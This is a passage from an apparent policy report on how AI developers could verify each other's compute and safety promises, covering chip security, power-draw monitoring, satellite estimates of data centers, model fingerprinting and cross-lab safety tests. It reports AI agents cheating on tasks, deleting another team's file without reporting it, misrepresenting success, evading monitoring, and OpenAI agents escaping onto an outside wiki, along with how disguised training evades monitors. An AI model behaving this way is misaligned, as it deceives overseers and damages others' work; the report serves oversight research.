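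A neutral facility would suit a proposal that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki made in November 2026. He suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). No developer would go past the limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but less good than other pacing proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. Pachocki said that comparing laboratories would be difficult. A facility could make this easier by testing every company's models on the same unpublished text, and it would not have to publish anyone's score. But it could test only the models that companies brought to it.

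### Six layers of evidence

No single method is conclusive, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They think each could verify compliance by itself if fully built. The last column below gives an example of how one layer could make up for another's weakness.

| Layer | Main weakness | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy | Taps and sensors from other makers |
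| Taps on the network between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Sensors that work with existing chips |
| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signs | They cannot tell exactly what a chip is computing | Re-running samples of the declared work |
| Whistleblower programs | The people who know may be few and loyal | Technical records, which do not depend on anyone coming forward |
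| Interviews with staff | People may lie without getting caught | Logs to compare with their answers |
| National intelligence | Outsiders can hardly check its findings | Devices that both sides have inspected |

Power readings and re-run samples are each weak evidence, but they can strengthen each other. Re-running samples of the declared work establishes what that work was, but it can't reveal work the developer didn't declare. A power meter helps with this because it gives a rough total of all the work a data center has done, though it can't identify that work. If the declared work adds up to the metered total, the data center can have done little undeclared work.

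Several mediocre layers can be very effective together. If each of the six missed half of all breaches, and their failures were unrelated, only one breach in 64 would escape all of them. Their false alarms would also add up, so developers would do better to investigate further after one alarm and accuse a rival only when a second layer also raises one. In practice, the failures may be related, since a loyal team that hid a training run from interviewers might also have written the logs.

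Baker and colleagues think that determined cheaters could probably get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation.

### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. Their estimates for particular methods varied a great deal:

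- Inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras immediately.
- Simple versions of secure chips for testing models would probably be available soon, though perhaps not secure enough against a powerful state.
- Limits on the connections between groups of chips would need only minor changes to existing technology.
- Engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.
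- Facilities for re-running work that both sides trust would be "a tall order".

They were still fairly hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They thought that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware.

Progress since then has been uneven. FlashProve shows that zero-knowledge proofs of a large model's replies have become practical for spot checks within about two years. At the meeting in May, participants thought proving which model is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since developers want to detect tampering with their own systems. Proving how much computing went into training was still a direction for future research. Two developers could therefore verify the models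 they sell much sooner than the pace of their progress, which is what most pacing commitments cover.

### Rival companies instead of rival states

Most of these tools were designed for governments that expect each other to cheat with the help of intelligence services. Fingerprints and re-run segments would also help two companies that are subject to the same courts, because an auditor may be unable to tell from reading a log whether it is true. Companies can, however, use simpler and less secure versions.

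Re-running transcripts is much easier between companies than between hostile states. Choi and colleagues' method requires a verifier that can see everything and keep it secret. Companies can hire such a verifier, but hostile states would struggle to find one. The verifier also needs chips like the developer's to repeat the developer's work, and it could rent them from the same cloud company.

A neutral facility would be easier for two companies to set up than for two countries. The United States and China would have to agree on a site, guards and every piece of equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic could use a locked room in a commercial data center, with enough security to deter either company from bribing a technician but without protection against a foreign army.

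Secure chips also become more useful. According to FAR.AI's summary, signed statements from chips are probably not enough alone when a powerful state controls the data center. But a developer that rents its chips does not control the building, and an engineer who attacked the hardware would risk prosecution. The cloud company could also confirm from its billing records how many chips the developer used and for how long. This works less well for developers that own their data centers, and some cloud companies compete with their customers or own shares in them.

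Zero-knowledge proofs require the same amount of computation whoever checks them. Companies need them less because they can use an auditor instead. The proofs may still appeal to a developer that fears giving any outsider access to its weights, and a "pass" gives competitors little of the commercial information that antitrust lawyers worry about.

Fingerprints are a good first step because they cost almost nothing and won't be convincing if they are made after a dispute begins. If OpenAI had given an auditor daily fingerprints of its training logs in the summer of 2026, it could now show a skeptical rival that it had not later rewritten its record of the August pause.

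Companies are at a disadvantage to states in finding facilities that a rival has not declared. National intelligence is the verification layer best suited to this, but a company that spied on a competitor in the same way would be breaking the law. It would have to look for hidden computing from outside, by lawful means.

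## Observation from outside: chips, power and data centers

A large data center is one of the hardest things for an AI developer to hide. The most powerful one known to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts, more than a tenth of New York City's peak demand. Building such a site requires land, permits, power lines and loans, and a rival can lawfully read many of the resulting records or pay someone else to read them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a data-center model that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

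### From satellite images to chip counts

Epoch AI publishes its estimates free of charge. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes four main steps:

1. The researchers look for sites in company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.
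2. They check for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation.
3. They estimate the power of the computing equipment from the type, number and size of the cooling units.
4. They work out which chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened, and divide the site's power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

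Analysts can estimate a data center's power use from its cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site has to remove. An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model used these details to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

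Permits also help where images are unclear. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can be used to estimate how much power the site needs. The largest AI data centers increasingly have too few to run the whole site, so Epoch AI compares the permit with other evidence.

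Images can show whether a building is in use. At Huawei's site in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, a crane still stood over one building in March 2026, and no water vapor rose from the building's cooling towers. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts the building as operational from that month.

Judging by manufacturers' specifications, Epoch AI's cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its errors have been smaller in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. In cases with another reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the reference data. A further analysis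 suggested that Epoch AI's estimates of the power used for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time.

Estimates of a data center's power are safer when they draw on several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI's six sources put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it chose 147. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Professional trackers also disagree. According to *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

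In late 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that the database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. More than half may therefore be at unlisted sites, though Epoch AI looks for the largest ones first. A rival would also have to keep buying new images, because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

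### How much training a site could do

A rival can use a site's power draw to estimate a rough upper limit on the training done there. Suppose the computing equipment draws 100 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. The site then holds about 71,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that rate, 90 days of training comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

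Those inputs suit 16-bit calculations on Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Newer chips do more work with the same power, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each worth 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The Abilene site has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, or roughly 1,240 per megawatt. A 100-megawatt site with the same chips could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than three times the first estimate.

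Each input could be wrong. The table changes one at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range | Resulting estimate (× 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the computing equipment | 100 MW | 71 to 140 MW | 5.4 to 10.7 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,240 | 790 to 1,240 | 4.9 to 7.6 |
| Share of top speed achieved | 40% | 25 to 50% | 4.8 to 9.5 |
| Length of training | 90 days | 60 to 120 days | 5.1 to 10.1 |

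The range for power is Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The lower figure for chips comes from New Carlisle, where Amazon's chips do less work per megawatt than those at Abilene. The other two ranges are assumptions. The site would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations if every input were at its low end, and 1.8 × 10²⁷ if every input were at its high end. Errors are rarely all in the same direction, so if they are independent, a range of about 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ is more realistic. Confusing the power of the computing equipment with that of the whole facility, which is 20 to 50 percent higher, could add another error.

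Even an estimate this rough can show that a developer's sites are too small to have broken a promise. If the limit were 10²⁸ operations, the 100-megawatt site could not have reached it in 90 days, so nobody would need to inspect the site. But the largest developers have far more capacity than they would need to break the limits now under discussion. At 40 percent of top speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a day.

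### Following the chips and the money

Chip sales are a second way to measure capacity, and they include chips in buildings that satellite analysts have not found. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes how Epoch AI estimates total sales and then divides the chips among buyers, using financial disclosures, capital spending and industry analysts' figures. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in China. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner.

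Knowing who owns a data center is less helpful when developers rent. OpenAI and Anthropic use data centers that belong to companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for any one site is often secret. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has therefore also estimated how much computing each of five leading developers uses (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* concludes that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025. It also notes that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A rival that credited all of SpaceX's chips to SpaceX's own models would overestimate SpaceX's computing and underestimate Anthropic's and Google's.

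Securities filings can expose such arrangements. In its filing to go public, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic was paying it $15 billion a year for access to its data centers, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures to WIRED (*SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*). Lenders' documents can be just as useful. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* used disclosures to identify nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. The debt financed leases of more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and of five data centers from the company Fluidstack. About $35 billion of it was for the chip systems. At Epoch AI's usual figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, that would buy about 1.3 gigawatts, which is consistent with the disclosed chip capacity.

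Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so American securities law requires it to publish audited annual accounts and quarterly reports. Because a false figure can lead to lawsuits or prosecution, these filings are much better evidence than a press release. Companies usually record the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research, which would include training. A rival could therefore check whether research spending fell after Anthropic promised to slow down. But spending might not fall even if Anthropic kept its promise, because a developer that has rented chips for years ahead pays for them whether or not it trains a large model, and can use them for smaller experiments in the meantime.

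Filings are also slow, because a quarterly report comes out weeks after the quarter ends, and a 90-day training run could be over by then. They are more useful for predicting what a company will be able to do later. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of chips, to come online from 2027, so competitors can expect its capacity to grow that year.

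### Telling training from serving customers

None of these records shows what the chips are doing. Even chips reserved for research may not be training the next model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

Electricity use can help show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers. In each step of training, thousands of chips calculate at full power and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Scher and Thiergart note that while Meta was training Llama 3.1, power use across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts in an instant. Serving customers doesn't produce this rhythm because their requests arrive at random.

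*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a facility's power supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm's speed drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a drifting signal. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm in 1 percent of the periods without a large run. A site that only served customers would still set off about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined a whole day's readings before flagging a site. The check can fail if a developer disguises its training, but over a day it still caught 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested.

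Those results come from simulated power readings, and nobody has repeated the test at a real data center with many chips. Some innocent work, such as running a model over a large batch of test questions, may draw power in a similar rhythm. The meter must also take at least two readings a second. An ordinary electricity meter records a total no more often than every few minutes, so a rival that obtained a site's electricity bills would learn almost nothing about training.

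Closer access gives clearer results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia chip. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and the system then flagged anything that differed from that recording. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But at that rate 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to sample the chips or respond only when many alarms occur together. The check can also fail without warning if the original recording is faulty.

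It is harder to tell from power how much computing took place. The energy an operation takes varies with the kind of arithmetic and the numbers involved, so the same electricity can support very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case, a meter and a check on the number format of the declared work could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116 percent of the chips' normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work might use a faster format. In an actual test, hidden work reached 41 percent. The limit on what could be hidden fell to about 6 percent only with much more access and favorable assumptions about the hidden work. A rough match between a site's declared work and its electricity use is therefore weaker evidence against hidden computing than it seems.

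Heavy traffic between chips could also reveal training, but most of it stays on cables inside the building, so someone watching the site's internet connection would miss it. Baker and colleagues propose network taps that could record random samples of the data passing in and out of the servers. Placing the taps between individual chips would show more but would be very difficult.

A developer might also spread one training run over several sites, perhaps for ordinary engineering reasons. Each site then shows weaker signs of the run, and an observer can work out the run's size only by finding all the sites and learning that they were working together. Scher and Thiergart accept that progress in distributed training may make checks on network traffic ineffective.

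All these methods require someone with lawful access to the building. A competitor might have that access because it is the developer's landlord, as SpaceX is Anthropic's, but the developer probably wouldn't agree to let a rival monitor it. It would be more likely to accept a meter installed by an evaluator who already works inside the company, or by an auditor hired by both companies.

### Sites that nobody has listed

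Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a data center has to be before outsiders can find it.

| Approximate size | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

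The 10-megawatt limit is based on one public study, in which software recognized every data center above that size in the images and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of top speed.

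That analysis concerns international agreements, in which a government might help conceal a site. An American developer would have to hide a site from local officials, its electricity supplier, its lenders and its own staff. It also has less reason to build a secret site, because it could do the forbidden work in a known data center.

### What developers must tell governments

Some governments require developers to report training compute directly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also record how much computing it used and provide that record on request. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Act protects trade secrets, so a rival can learn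 that a model is on the list without learning how much computing went into it. The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission may never hear about one that a developer keeps for internal use.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which models they cover. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which a private promise might leave unclear, but does not require developers to publish the number. A federal order under President Biden required companies to report models above 10²⁶ operations to the government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

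These thresholds separate frontier developers from everyone else, but do little to distinguish one frontier model from another. Colossus 2 could pass the European threshold in about two and a half hours. Rivals need the actual compute totals, or at least an answer from someone who has seen them. Developers that already prepare these figures for EU regulators could give the same documents to a shared auditor, who could compare them with outside estimates of each company's capacity.

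### Tools from nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations body that checks whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. It routinely compares what a country reports with what inspectors find and what analysts learn from public sources and other countries. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail.

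| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Krawec's view of its feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information | A shared database of model releases, research papers, company disclosures and chip shipments | High, because it needs nobody's consent |
| Voluntary reports beyond a country's legal duties | Extra reports on compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium, because companies must choose to take part |
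| An itemized list of nuclear material at each site | A confidential list of the hardware in each data center | Low, because it needs an authority with power to demand it |

The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility, and analysts correct the labels, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day. Epoch AI already does something similar for data centers. A wider version could help developers agree on the basic facts before they argue about a breach.

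The itemized list would add the most, because it would let inspectors look for missing chips the way nuclear inspectors look for missing uranium. Suppose a developer starts a quarter with 500,000 chips, receives 100,000 and retires 20,000, which should leave 580,000. If inspectors count only 560,000, the developer has to explain the missing 20,000. If each missing chip is equivalent to an H100, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks.

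Counting chips proves less than counting nuclear material, because a chip can do forbidden work without leaving its rack. But two companies could start counting without waiting for the international authority that Krawec has in mind, by giving one auditor their hardware lists, delivery records from chip suppliers and bills from cloud companies. A developer that wanted to leave chips off its list would then have to persuade its suppliers to omit them from their records too.

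## Observation from outside: released models, hiring, publications and leaks

A competitor can also study the models that a developer sells. Anyone with an account can send thousands of questions to GPT, Claude or Gemini through an API, which connects a customer's software to a model on someone else's computers. The competitor can also read the developer's job advertisements, research papers and press coverage. Studying products mostly helps to check promises about what a company releases and how its models behave, which data-center images cannot show.

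### Whether a service runs the model it names

Suppose a developer promises to sell only the version of a model that outside evaluators have tested. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how a customer could check a claim of this kind. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model rarely gives the same answer twice. The test therefore compares two collections of replies:

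1. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a reference copy of the model.
2. For any two replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The tester averages these counts within the service's replies (S), within the reference replies (R) and between the two collections (B). The distance between the collections is S + R − 2B.
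4. Software shuffles the replies between the two collections many times, to see how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

If S, R and B are all 12, the distance is zero. If S and R are 12 but B is only 9, the distance is 6. The tester concludes that the models differ if shuffling almost never produces a distance of 6.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median 77 percent chance of detecting an altered model and a 5 percent chance of flagging an unaltered one. The alterations included storing the weights less precisely to save money. The test could nearly always tell unrelated models apart, but it detected a swap between closely related models in Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

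In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried the method on 31 Llama services from nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services gave replies that differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. A seller might have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly, and the test cannot distinguish an innocent change from a dishonest one, so the results do not show that the eleven services cheated their customers.

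The researchers used Meta's published weights as a reference copy. A rival has no such copy of GPT or Claude, but it could compare the model's current replies with those an outside evaluator saved while testing the approved version. The developer would then have to announce every update, because a routine fix could also change the replies.

The problem persisted in 2026, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model services from three resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's replies with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On medical questions, a Gemini model that scored 84 percent through Google's own service scored about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as supporting evidence rather than proof, and warn that a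 service that passes once may run a different model later. A rival would therefore need to buy access directly from the developer and repeat the test.

Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve can answer the same question with much more certainty, but the developer has to produce them, whereas anyone with an account can run a statistical test.

Outsiders can also use an interface to learn facts that a developer has kept private. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. This confirmed the models' hidden dimensions (how many numbers a model uses to represent each token), which were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo.

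The hidden dimension alone gives only a rough idea of a model's size. In a standard design, the number of weights is about 12 × the number of layers × the square of the hidden dimension. With a dimension of 2,048, a model would have about 0.6 billion weights if it had 12 layers, 1.2 billion if it had 24, and 2.4 billion if it had 48. To estimate training compute, a rival would also need to know how much data the developer used. Carlini and colleagues also discussed defenses, so a competitor in 2026 can't count on the same method working.

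### How released models behave

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. According to TechBriefly (2025), each gave the other API access to versions with fewer safeguards, so that the safeguards would not interfere with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were slightly better than its own o3 model at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini roughly in line with its own models but was worried about misuse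 of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Each company reported at least one result in which its rival did well, which makes the findings more believable. But OpenAI warned against exact comparisons. Its testers had developed some of the attacks against its own models and then replayed them on Claude, which may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. The results also came late, as OpenAI published them on 27 August, after it had launched GPT-5.

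Rivals that regularly examine each other might exaggerate each other's faults, or quietly agree to be gentle. An outside tester has less reason to do either. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

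Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

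Scores for Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a good score for one model is weak evidence about the company's others. Rankings also change with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If Anthropic had promised a rate below 3 percent on this test, the result would not show whether it had kept the promise. A tester who saw no cheating in 100 independent runs could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 3 percent. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, however, so adding scenarios would help more than repeating the same ones.

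Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. It pays for the public tests itself, although Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers. A rival relying on the scores would want to know which developers buy them.

Models may also behave differently in ordinary use than in tests, and testers can miss some of what happens. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates it found as minimums, because the monitor may overlook some cases. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Such evidence depends on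 users being willing to share their records.

Outside tests can check whether a developer has kept a released model below a promised failure rate on a named test, or kept a promised safeguard in place after launch. They can't check most promises about how a company developed the model, because a developer could skip a promised pause and still release a model that behaves very well.

### Traces on other people's computers

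A promise to contain AI agents is easier to check from outside than most promises about unreleased models, because an agent that escapes may leave evidence on someone else's system. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, where they appear to have coordinated with each other. The edits went unnoticed until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI stayed quiet about the activity for weeks before acknowledging it.

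The outside researchers reached the right conclusion about two months after the activity ended. Victims can be faster. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. In both cases someone had to notice the intrusion and then connect it to a company, so a rival cannot conclude from a lack of such reports that another developer's agents have never escaped.

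### Hiring, papers and press reports

Outsiders have sometimes detected secret work because publications stopped. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. The clue was strong because scientists had previously published such work freely. AI companies, however, have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety. A lack of publications in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a company is hiding any particular project.

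Hiring can reveal a company's plans well before its products do. OpenAI hired a former leader of Google's chip program in 2023 and announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own chips with Broadcom. An observer could have correctly predicted this from the hire, but would have waited two years for confirmation. A job advertisement is weaker evidence than a hire, because the company may be replacing someone or may never fill the post.

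Outsiders can misread a departure even when a leak points them to a real project. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 with little explanation. Reuters soon reported that researchers had warned the board about a potentially powerful discovery called Q*, and many people supposed that a dangerous breakthrough had led to the dismissal. OpenAI later said that a law firm's review had attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Q* was a real project, however. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was still working on it under the name Strawberry, and two months later the company released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

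A leak can correctly report that a model exists but give a release date that turns out to be wrong. The Verge reported in October 2024 that OpenAI planned to release a model called Orion by December. Altman called this "fake news", but OpenAI released Orion the following February as GPT-4.5. The reporters may have had the wrong date, or OpenAI may have changed its plans after the reporters learned of them. A rival could not have known which, and would have been wrong to treat Altman's denial as proof that the model did not exist.

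Readers can also trust a figure because of who published it. In October 2023, a paper by Microsoft researchers gave the size of gpt-3.5-turbo as 20 billion weights. Many readers took this for inside information, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner. The researchers withdrew the paper and said they had no direct knowledge of the figure and had taken it from a published article.

### How often outsiders are right

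These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because people remember striking successes and failures and forget the many predictions that came to nothing. To measure one, analysts would have to write down every prediction in advance, with a deadline and a probability, and later count the predictions that failed or that nobody could settle along with the successes. The record would have to be fairly long, because if an analyst got 14 of 20 predictions right, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent.

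Even a well-measured sign may be weak evidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer is secretly training a very large model. Suppose also that publications drop suddenly in 60 percent of cases with a secret run and in 30 percent of cases without one. Seeing the drop should raise the rival's estimate to only 18 percent. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 47 percent. But a newspaper story, an analyst's note and a post by a former employee may all repeat one rumor, in which case they count as one sign.

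An embedded evaluator could help measure the success rate of such predictions. Analysts would give the evaluator sealed predictions about a developer's unreleased work, and the evaluator would report only how many were correct. This would work best with a large batch, since a score for one or two predictions would reveal the secrets.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Outside tests cover the models that customers can use, which may not include a developer's strongest model. For example, a competitor that tested OpenAI's public products during the month OpenAI held back Astra would have learned nothing about how Astra behaved.

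Release dates are a poor guide to when a company trained its models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it in March 2023, so a rival that judged OpenAI's progress from its products would have had information about seven months out of date. The gap also varies. A company can release models more often by shortening its final tests, without training them any faster. It can also appear to slow down while its development speeds up if it keeps its best models for its own researchers.

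A promise to release a model soon after training would make outside tests more useful, but it conflicts with promises to test the model carefully before release. Developers could instead give an outside evaluator access to each new model when they start using it internally. The evaluator could run the tests that rivals run on released models and record when internal use began.

### What a competitor may lawfully do

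The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper in themselves. A competitor can therefore read job advertisements and research papers, and can usually draw conclusions from a product it has lawfully bought.

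The line between legal and improper observation is not always clear. In 1970, a federal appeals court ruled that photographing a half-built DuPont chemical plant from an airplane could be improper under Texas law, even though the photographers had not trespassed or broken any aviation rules. The equipment was still uncovered, and the court thought it unreasonable to make DuPont put a roof over a building site to keep out spies. Commercial satellite images of a finished data center differ from those photographs, but a rival that commissioned close-up pictures of equipment during construction would be taking a legal risk.

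A developer's terms of service may also prohibit customers from extracting parts of a model, even if trade-secret law allows it. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but had said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Two developers that want to check each other's released models could put that exception in writing, so that neither could end the tests by closing an account.

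Hiring carries the greatest legal risk. A company may hire a rival's engineer and use their general skills, but it may not ask them for the rival's confidential training plans. Wanting to check a safety promise would not by itself make such a request lawful.

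## Company reports compared with company promises

Developers also report on their own conduct, mainly in safety plans, often called frameworks, and in model cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. They contain facts from inside the company, but the company chooses which facts to include. Several groups have compared these documents with the companies' promises.

### The scorecards

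The most systematic comparison is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues. It covers eight commitments that 16 companies made under President Biden, divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits staff access to its model weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. No other sources were used.

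OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its individual scores are too low to produce that figure.)

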